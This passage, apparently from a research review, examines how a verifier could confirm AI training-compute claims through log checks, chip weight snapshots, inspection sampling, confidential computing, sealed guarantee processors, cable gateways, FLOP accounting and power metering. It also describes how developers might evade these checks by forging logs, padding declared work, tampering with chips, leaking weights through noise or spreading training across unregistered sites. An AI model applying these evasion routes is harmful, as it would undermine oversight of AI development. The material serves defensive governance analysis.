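A Verifier with a well-chosen tolerance would catch most existing forgeries. The forgeries that came closest to passing replaced a single example, and even then the error varied greatly during training. If a run passes through its data many times, a forger would have to replace that example successfully on every pass.

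The right tolerance is hard to choose when the Verifier's hardware differs from the hardware used for training. In one of the paper's examples, a Verifier measures noise of about 10⁻⁸ on its own chip and uses that as the limit. An honest log from another type of chip could differ by as much as 10⁻⁶, so the Verifier would reject it.

Suliman and colleagues also asked whether different data could produce exactly the same gradient. They proved that this is impossible for a simple type of network and a batch of one example. With larger batches, infinitely many alternatives can produce the same gradient, because it is an average over the whole batch. But these alternatives may contain impossible data, such as pixel values that are not whole numbers between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid alternatives is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it. Even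 if an alternative batch has mathematically the same gradient, it might round differently on a chip, and a Verifier that requires bit-exact repetition would detect the difference.

An earlier theorem is less reassuring. If two datasets come from the same source, then for any tolerance above zero, the chance that a batch from one can pass for a batch from the other approaches 1 as batches grow. This result holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and it doesn't cover a developer that replaces data with data of a very different kind. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that results from small batches apply to the very large batches that frontier developers use.

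Data forging is a greater threat to claims about data than to claims about compute. The known methods replace one batch with another of the same size, so the number of steps and the total FLOP stay the same. The seed that Choi and colleagues propose makes forging much harder, because changing any data point changes the required starting weights. The real checkpoints then no longer match the log, even if the gradients agree closely.

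Neither result settles whether a second valid history with different checkpoints could exist. Suliman and colleagues describe this as an open question if the history must consist of honest updates of ordinary size.

### Training data that don't exist yet

Both the seed defence and the advance commitment require the complete dataset before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own answers, so the data for step 1,000 depend on the weights after step 999 and there is no complete dataset to hash at the beginning. The seed defence therefore doesn't apply, and Choi and colleagues also exclude methods that train several models together. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to reinforcement learning. This gap is serious because leading developers now use reinforcement learning in training their strongest models.

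Choi and colleagues' extension for data that arrive in stages uses a new seed for each dataset. Each dataset must be large enough that the Prover can't try seeds until it gets the order it wants. Ten data points have only about 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can search easily.

This suits a developer that adds a large collection of new documents every month, but it gives less protection than a single seed for the whole run. From the second dataset onwards, the seed fixes only the order of the data, because the starting weights come from the previous stage. The Prover also knows those weights when it assembles the next dataset, so it is no longer choosing data for an unknown model.

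The extension works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model may produce new data for every step. Each stage would then be a single small batch. The gradient is an average over the batch, so the order of the data within it makes no difference apart from rounding. The seed would therefore constrain almost nothing about the training.

A Prover could still commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds that generate the data. If the calculations were bit-exact, the Verifier could start from a checkpoint, regenerate the model's answers and confirm that they match the log. That would prevent the Prover from choosing the answers freely. Each check would take more computation, because the Verifier would have to regenerate the data as well as repeat the training.

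This approach works only if everything that affects the data can be reproduced. A scoring program can be rerun, but a live website may have changed, and human raters may give different scores the second time. For data from websites or raters, the Verifier would need a trustworthy record made during training.

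## Connecting the log to the chips that did the work

The Prover writes the training log, decides what goes into it and publishes the commitments to it. If every check described so far succeeds, the Verifier knows that the files agree with one another. It still doesn't know which machines did the training, when they did it, or what else they did. Suppose a data centre spends March training a very large model, and its owner hands over a flawless log of a smaller model that it trained in January. The log would pass every check, and to detect the March model the Verifier would need evidence from March that the owner didn't write.

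### Weight snapshots

Shavit's weight snapshots are meant to supply that evidence. At random moments, the firmware freezes a chip and hashes the part of the model's weights stored in the chip's memory. Each gradient step updates these weights, so each hash records a recent result of the run. The Prover stores a full copy of the hashed weights on the host computer, while the firmware saves the hash in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before resuming. When the Verifier collects the hashes, the Prover must produce the matching copies and a training transcript that accounts for each one.

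To compare a transcript with a snapshot, the Verifier starts from the last logged checkpoint before the snapshot and trains up to the step at which the chip froze. It then measures the distance between the stored copy and the part of the retrained model that this chip held. The hash shows that the Prover hasn't altered the copy since March. The Verifier can still allow the usual tolerance for hardware noise, because it compares the weights themselves rather than their hashes.

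In the example, the chips would hold hashes of weights that the training described in the January log can't produce. The owner would have to explain those hashes by providing a log of the model it actually trained. Shavit would treat a refusal to explain them as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

The Verifier also has to know that the chips ran the right firmware. Some chips start only with firmware signed by the manufacturer, and NVIDIA has used such a mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Shavit wants chipmakers to sign only firmware that takes snapshots, and chips to reject older versions. The Verifier would then be relying on the chipmaker as well, so the signature is much weaker evidence if the Verifier suspects that the chipmaker is working with the Prover.

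Snapshots also slow training, because the other chips in a run may have to wait while one is frozen. At the rate Shavit uses in his calculations, 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 16,384 chips would pause about every 53 seconds. If each pause lasted half a second and held up the whole run, training would take about 1 percent longer. With 100,000 chips, the pauses would come about every nine seconds and add about 6 percent. Rarer snapshots would reduce this overhead, but more chips would then finish a run without recording anything an inspector could use.

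### Obstacles on the chip

The firmware has to find the weights before it can copy them, and different training programs store them in different regions of memory. Shavit suggests recording the regions claimed to hold the weights, along with a copy of the compiled program, so the Verifier can later compare both with the source code. A stricter option is to have the chip run only programs that a server trusted by the Verifier has examined and signed. That would prevent false claims about memory, but developers change their code constantly and would need approval for every new version.

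A snapshot also contains only one chip's share of the model, so the Verifier depends on the transcript for the rest. Shavit argues that inventing the rest would be very hard, assuming that the snapshot includes weights from more than one layer of the network. It may not, depending on how the developer divided the model among chips.

The same chips also run climate simulations and serve finished AI models to users. Serving a model is easier to verify because the chip's memory then holds weights that can be matched to a training transcript. For other work, Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a neural network, so he would exempt some chips for now. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using signals such as power and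 network traffic have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who try to disguise their work.

Even on monitored chips, the Prover must keep transcripts of small experiments as well as large runs, because without a transcript the Verifier can't tell whether a fragment came from a model trained in an afternoon or one trained over six months.

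Developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Because developers could train models on these chips, or less efficiently on ordinary ones, the system can't reliably detect runs below a certain size. The older chips will matter less only as newer ones outperform them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a security device to all leading designs, and that the older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years is a reasonable guide for any feature that requires new chips, though firmware updates could reach some existing chips sooner.

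### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Chips could report their hashes remotely, but a determined owner might interfere with them, so Shavit adds physical inspections of a random sample. The inspector checks that each chip's serial number matches the register of chip owners, which also shows that the Prover hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the stored hashes and checks for tampering. The inspection can happen in the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

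The sample has to include at least one chip that took part in a forbidden run and recorded a snapshot of it. The number of chips s to inspect in each round is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T

where

- p is the desired probability of detection;
- H is the size of the run in FLOP;
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip performs per day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
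- C is the number of chips that the Prover owns;
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- Tₘ is the number of days between inspection rounds.

The fraction H/aTC is the smallest share of the Prover's chips that could complete the run in the available time. The expression 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a participating chip recorded at least one snapshot between two inspections. Their product is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms convert this chance into the number of inspections needed, by the same reasoning as for random checks of log segments, and the factor Tₘ/T divides that number among the rounds.

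Suppose a Prover owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and the Verifier wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day.

1. The run needs about 115,000 chip-days, which is 314 chips working for a year, or 0.314 percent of the stock.
2. With 0.1 snapshots per day and an inspection round every 30 days, a chip records three snapshots per round on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent.
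3. A single random inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of about 0.298 percent.
4. Reaching 90 percent takes log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections.
5. Spread over the year, that is about 63 chips every 30 days.

The Verifier would inspect less than 1 percent of the chips in a year. The 90 percent chance of detection applies to the whole year-long run, so the chance in any one month is much lower. Finishing sooner wouldn't help the Prover, because if it used about 3,800 chips for a single month, that month's 63 inspections would still have about a 90 percent chance of finding one of them. Shavit also calculates that spreading a run over more time and fewer chips reduces the probability of detection by less than 5 percent.

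The number of inspections depends heavily on the size of the run and the number of chips:

| Run | FLOP | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| The run in the example | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| A projected larger run | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

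The last column matters because several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so an international Verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates about 232,000 inspections a year to detect a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

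### What the inspection numbers assume

The formula assumes that chips always work at full speed. Chips in real runs are slower, so a developer needs more of them, and the formula overestimates how many inspections are needed. At 40 percent of full speed, the example run would occupy 785 chips, and about 308 inspections a year would be enough.

Other assumptions favour the Prover. The Verifier must have a complete list of chips to draw from, and every inspected chip must contain either genuine hashes or visible signs of tampering. A single snapshot must also be enough to expose the violation. That requires a transcript check that rejects false histories, so the 90 percent figure also depends on the unproved uniqueness premise.

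The 90 percent guarantee also applies only to runs of at least 2H, twice the stated size, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example. A snapshot from before the run passes the limit isn't incriminating, because the Prover could have stopped there, so the calculation counts only snapshots from the second H FLOP of training. Halving H in the formula extends the guarantee down to runs of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but raises the number of inspections to about 1,540 a year.

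The chip speeds are out of date as well. According to NVIDIA's specifications, each of its newer Rubin chips performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic (1.6 × 10²⁰ for 40,000 chips). At that speed, 79 chips could complete the example run in a year, and the Verifier would need about 3,090 inspections instead of 771. If a developer could do all the training in 8-bit arithmetic at the rated speed, the Verifier would need about 13,500 inspections.

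A higher compute limit brings the number of inspections back down. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, the formula gives about 305 inspections a year for 100,000 Rubin chips using 16-bit arithmetic. Sampling can therefore remain practical for the largest runs, but it will require more inspections with each generation of chips if the limit stays the same.

### Tampering by the chip's owner

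An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip, and enough skill and money, can undermine its attestation and its control over which firmware runs. Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from an inspector, especially if its packaging shows when it has been opened. The owner would have to tamper with every chip that recorded the run, and the Verifier would need to find only one tampered chip.

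Ansari reaches a similar conclusion by considering different adversaries. Signed firmware and similar protections can in principle deal with companies that want to avoid reporting rules. A state with a specialised laboratory can defeat the protections on individual chips, but doing this to thousands is economically implausible. The greater danger from states is a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run and leave no damage for an inspector to find. For tampering after manufacture, Ansari recommends the standard used in nuclear inspections, which accepts that violations may be physically possible as long as they leave evidence.

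Petrie and Aarne think seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring could be adapted for AI data centres fairly easily, and estimate that this would take two to ten person-years of work. Some Cold War seals have reportedly been broken, so they recommend combining several kinds of protection. Repairs are a practical difficulty because technicians need access to failed hardware and the Verifier has to distinguish maintenance from tampering.

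### Other possible witnesses

Weight snapshots are one of several sources of evidence not written by the Prover. The alternatives differ mainly in how close to the calculation the evidence is collected and in whom the Verifier has to trust.

| Witness | What it observes | Whom or what one must trust | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | The weights in a chip's memory at random moments | The chipmaker, backed by inspections | A design |
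| Attested confidential computing | Which software and data a chip loaded | The chipmaker and its suppliers | Commercial products |
| FlexHEG | Data and instructions entering and leaving a chip, and parts of its memory | The makers of an added processor and a sealed enclosure | A design, and a prototype that measures power |
| Traffic gateway | Everything entering and leaving a data centre by cable | Physical surveillance of the site | A design |

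### Attested confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps a program's code and data hidden from everyone else who uses or operates the machine. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign an attestation of the software it has loaded. Petrie and Aarne describe how this could support a training log. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the starting software and a temporary key, which then signs all code and data loaded afterwards. An auditor with the full log can check it against the signatures. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing such records.

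If the Verifier trusts the signatures, it has direct evidence that a particular program ran on particular data, whereas a weight snapshot gives only indirect evidence. But the owner can also run software that produces no signed record, so attestation can confirm a declared run without showing that the chips did nothing else.

Confidential computing is the furthest along because cloud customers want it for their own security. In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it didn't yet support work spread across several AI chips. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in 2026, as the first system to extend this protection across a whole rack, including 72 AI chips, 36 main processors and the connections between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system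 is in production and lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

A run on 16,384 chips would fill 228 of these racks, so the Verifier would still have to combine many attestations into one account of the training. The commercial product is also designed to protect a customer's data from the company that operates the machines. A regulator's problem is harder, because the developer under inspection may own the machines and have a strong motive to interfere with them. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA didn't claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. If one state were verifying a rival's training, the Verifier might also have to trust a chipmaker based in the rival country.

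### A sealed processor beside each chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seal both in a protective enclosure. Petrie and colleagues want it to replace a neutral inspector, because rival states would struggle to agree on one. The processor could check a claim and sign the result without revealing the developer's data or code.

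Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor. The processor could also read the chip's memory, take snapshots of the kind Shavit proposed, and repeat a small random sample of the calculations. The Verifier would then rely less on records produced by the AI chip itself. Encrypting all traffic between H100 chips would take about 3 percent of their computing power, according to a rough estimate in the paper.

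The processors could also count the computation behind a model. Each would keep a list of the chips whose results had reached its own chip, with the number of operations each of those chips had performed, and attach the list to any data it sent. A processor that received a list would add any new chips to its own list and keep the higher count for each chip already there.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

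Such a count could also make it harder to report one long run as several short ones. Data entering the cluster might include a model from an earlier run, so Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's confirmation of the data's origin or proof that the data was already several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, a developer could still reach 10²⁷, but would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

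The Verifier would have to trust whoever designed and made the guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to combine processors from three manufacturers and accept the answer that at least two give. Updates could require signatures from several governments. The enclosure is also hard to design, because it has to keep intruders out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but more chips inside it would fail and need repair.

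Most of this has been proposed but not built. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules", and the existing prototype measures power use without observing the data. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment within two to four years if the parts fit existing machines. They would prefer to start with the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because it is easier to replace than the AI chip. However, data moving between chips inside a server may never pass through this card. They wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic.

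### A gateway for the whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the chips unchanged and monitoring the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. A gateway would hash the content passing through and send only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover would keep the content. Later, the Verifier would choose hashes at random, and the Prover would have to supply the matching content to a secure facility that repeats the declared computation. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

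Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, would let each side observe the signals from equipment it doesn't trust. The Prover could confirm that only hashes reached the Verifier, and the Verifier could confirm that nobody had changed them on the way. When the gateway needed a random number, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two. This removes the need for a trusted chipmaker, but the Verifier must be sure that the site has no other way to communicate, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that surveillance to others.

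For a training log, the hashes could help confirm when the dataset entered the site and when the finished model left. They provide little evidence of what happened in between, because a training run can proceed for weeks inside the building without sending its results anywhere. The gateway is meant to make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building.

The design focuses on traffic between a language model and its users, where hardware noise also makes verification harder. If the Verifier accepts small deviations when it repeats the model's answers, it can't tell whether they are noise or hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Bit-exact determinism could prevent most of this leakage.

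Nobody has built the gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built traffic-filtering devices that work at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, and they are also working on devices for the links between chips. Those devices would observe the training itself, as would the recorder in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' cryptographic protocol.

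### How soon could a Verifier use them?

Ansari rated twenty governance mechanisms in April 2026, two months before the gateway paper appeared. FlexHEGs and training transcripts with weight snapshots both fall into the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari considered attestation based on commercial products a near-term option, but put a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips under "requires R&D" too, partly because confidential computing didn't yet cover several AI chips at once. Vera Rubin has weakened that objection, but not the one about physical security.

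Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips today, but the chips don't yet store the hashes that Shavit wants inspectors to read.

Ansari cites an estimate that governance features on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to reach enough chips. During that time, chip manufacturing may spread to more countries and companies, which would make it harder to require the features everywhere.

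*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends developing several largely independent kinds of evidence. Features inside chips could eventually give the most detailed view, while external devices are easier to add to existing hardware. A developer could probably circumvent either one until researchers solve many technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If all this evidence were available, a developer with a false log would have to make it agree with the hardware records and rely on the silence of everyone who worked on the real run.

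## From an authentic log to a compute figure

Suppose the training recorded in a log can be reproduced, the log matches the hashes from the chips, and nobody could feasibly have invented it. Working out how much computation the logged steps took is then mostly arithmetic, but showing that there were no other steps is much harder.

### Counting the operations

In a "dense" language model, every token passes through every weight, and the usual estimate is

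C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. When the network makes a prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Calculating the gradient takes about four more. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

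The same formula and the same total for Llama appear in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

A Verifier can take N from the logged architecture and D from the logged batches, counting repeated tokens each time the run processes them. The formula leaves out some work, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with each other. For a more precise figure, Baker and colleagues suggest re-running part of the job with tools that count the operations.

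For sparse models, N should count only the weights used for each token. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only a few of the network's parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that Rahman lists. Using all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

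In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training data. For a model with N weights, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on one takes about 6N. If a model with 100 billion weights generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on 2 trillion, generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. A transcript that contained only the gradient steps would omit more than 60 percent of the total, not counting any second model that scored the answers.

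Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, raises a similar problem. A model with 400 billion weights uses about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. One could also count the compute used to train that model. But developers often generate data with their previous model, which may itself have been trained on an earlier model's output, so the counting rule needs a cutoff.

Developers also use compute on runs that fail, on training they discard when they go back to an earlier checkpoint, and on small models that they train to test settings. None of this lies on the path from the starting weights to the final ones, so an accurate transcript of the finished model's training can omit it. The omission matters a great deal for a treaty that caps a country's total training, but hardly at all for a law that uses compute as a rough guide to what a model can do.

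### What the European rules count

The AI Act's recitals list pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as examples of what counts toward the EU's cumulative compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

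Their annex accepts any estimation method whose overall error stays within 30 percent of the reported figure, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It describes two methods, tracking chip usage and calculating the operations from the model's architecture. A provider that notifies the Commission must also state its method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

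With a 30 percent margin, a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ limit. Any honest estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could come from a model over the limit.

The two methods can also produce different figures for the same run. Chips often repeat a calculation because fetching the stored result would take longer. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which exclude these repeats, from hardware FLOP, which include them. An estimate from chip time also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed actually achieved, which can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. If 16,384 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second work for 67 days, they perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent utilisation and 4.7 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. A Verifier with an authentic transcript should calculate compute from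 the architecture and use chip time as a cross-check.

### At least and at most

Proof-of-Learning was a defence against people who exaggerate their work, so it was meant to show that *at least* a claimed amount of training took place. A compute limit requires evidence that *at most* a certain amount did. The Verifier can establish the lower bound by re-running the steps in a genuine log, but no number of genuine steps can establish the upper bound, because there may have been other steps outside the log.

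Suppose a developer files a log showing 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that started from weights someone had already trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Every segment reproduces, the commitment predates the run, the snapshots match and the arithmetic is correct. The log's total is 40 percent below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model's cumulative compute is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 percent above it.

For a single model, a Verifier can close most of this gap. If the run began from random weights that the Verifier can recompute, the log omits no earlier training. If the logged segments are faithful and form an unbroken chain, it omits no training in the middle. If the model in use has exactly the weights of the last checkpoint, nobody trained it further. As long as uniqueness also holds, the log then covers every gradient step behind the model, though not the compute used to generate its training data.

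A developer that builds on another company's model can't provide a log that starts from random weights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. In the example, the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the changes took 6 × 10²⁴, well above the threshold of about 2.7 × 10²⁴. But the developer has to document only its own changes, so it could accurately report just the 6 × 10²⁴. The Verifier needs the figure for the original model from the company that trained it. If that company published the number of weights and tokens, the Verifier can estimate the compute with the formula, but the estimate is only as reliable as those numbers.

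To verify that a developer or country has no model above the limit, the Verifier has to account for all the machines that could have trained one, because even a perfect log of one model is no evidence against the existence of a second, undisclosed model.

### Accounting for chip time

The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe amounts to a subtraction:

undeclared work ≤ what the chips could have done − declared work that the Verifier has confirmed

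The upper bound on hidden work therefore depends on a lower bound on declared work, so a method like Proof-of-Learning can help enforce a ceiling after all. But a developer with a hidden run again has an incentive to exaggerate its other work, because invented work can account for the chip time the hidden run used. Baker and colleagues propose looking for jobs that appear in the records more than once, requiring that intermediate results be reproducible, and checking the code for calculations that serve no purpose. They expect such padding to be the hardest to deal with.

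At a large site, even a small remainder after the subtraction can be enough for a large training run. In a year, 100,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the Verifier confirms 99 percent of that, the remaining 1 percent is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. To rule out a model above the American threshold of 10²⁶, the Verifier would need to confirm about 92 percent.

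Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records, since they log chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. However, each company's records cover only its own cloud, and they leave out machines that developers own.

The Verifier then has to convert chip-hours into operations. Baker and colleagues suggest the Verifier could assume the declared work ran about as efficiently as is practical, and treat any additional chip time as unexplained. This can make an honest but inefficient developer look guilty. At 50 percent utilisation, a run the size of Llama's takes 0.88 million chip-days, while at 40 percent it takes 1.10 million. A Verifier that assumed 50 percent would find 0.22 million chip-days unexplained, enough for another 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues propose helping such developers improve their efficiency.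 The Verifier could also estimate the operations from physical measurements such as power.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, which a meter on the supply cable can measure without relying on the operator's chips or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from such a meter.

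The main difficulty is that operations don't all use the same amount of energy. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats and by a factor of 1.88 depending on the values in the calculation. The same amount of electricity can therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations. The chip's power draw with no declared work running also varied, from 62.9 to 96.2 watts.

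If the declared work really ran, the energy reading limits the hidden work to

C_hidden ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, and r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of the operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared number format.

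| What the Verifier knows, apart from the energy reading | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as a realistic piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

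The top figure exceeds 1 because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. It is deliberately pessimistic, since it combines extremes that may never occur together. But in a test with real schedules, a run could still do undeclared work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have used.

The figure drops to 0.34 only if the Verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. No method for observing clock speed from outside is ready for use, and without one the figure stays near 1. Re-running the work on a different kind of chip would also make the estimate less accurate.

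Power readings are still useful in some situations. A chip fully occupied by confirmed work has no room for hidden work. If the owner declares a chip idle, the formula leaves room for hidden work using about 26 percent of its capacity, so a hall of supposedly idle chips couldn't run at full speed without exceeding the allowed energy.

These measurements come from single A100s and their built-in energy counters, and nobody has extended the bound to a whole facility. If the best figure held for 100,000 H100s running for a year, about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations could go undetected, nearly twice the American threshold. That amount would stay below 10²⁵ only if the site had no more than about 5,400 chips. So power readings alone are unlikely to show that a log from a large data centre is complete.

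### Training spread over many sites

A Verifier that accounts for every known data centre could still miss a run that happened elsewhere. Large runs traditionally needed thousands of chips in one place, because the chips exchange data at every step. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for multiple steps before combining their results, so ordinary internet connections can be enough to link the groups.

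Rahman built a simulator to estimate how far this could go. It starts with the total number of operations and reduces it to account for the efficiency lost when groups drift apart, compress what they send and learn from different data. The main scenario allows each site the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, the most it could have without registering under a treaty that Aaron Scher and others proposed in 2025. Each site has a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and training can last up to two years.

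| Training compute | Where the limit comes from | Unregistered sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | American states | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The resulting models would be worse than is usual for their compute. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. In the simulation, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model no better than one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

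The larger figures are also less certain. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times that many copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good data. People have therefore already come close to passing the proposed treaty's limit this way, but passing the American limit this way is speculative.

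Satellite images and power-grid records would be of little help in finding such small sites, and Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring as very weak. The purchases and the people involved are easier to detect, because hundreds of sites need chips, installation and maintenance. Inspecting one site may also produce evidence of the others. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private developers, but rates the register as medium and whistleblower programmes as low against states. Short-notice inspections are rated medium against both.

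Rahman also recommends registering sites by memory as well as speed, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, which would mean more purchases and more potential witnesses.

Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training can spread one run across many buildings. They also suggested physically restricting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips, so that the chips can serve a finished language model but can't contribute efficiently to a larger run. Rahman's simulation gives this idea some support, since cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Inspectors could enforce such a limit in a data centre whose cables they control,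 but could hardly do so on the public internet.

### Combining the evidence

For a claim about everything a developer or a state has done, Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's work into four tasks:

1. confirm that the declared work took place as described;
2. confirm that this work complied with the rules;
3. rule out large undeclared jobs in known data centres;
4. rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

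Training logs help with the declared work. They can contribute to the accounting for known data centres, but they say nothing about hidden ones.

What Baker and colleagues call a layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks. They describe six:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that record traffic between chips;
- physical sensors, combined with re-running declared work;
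- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

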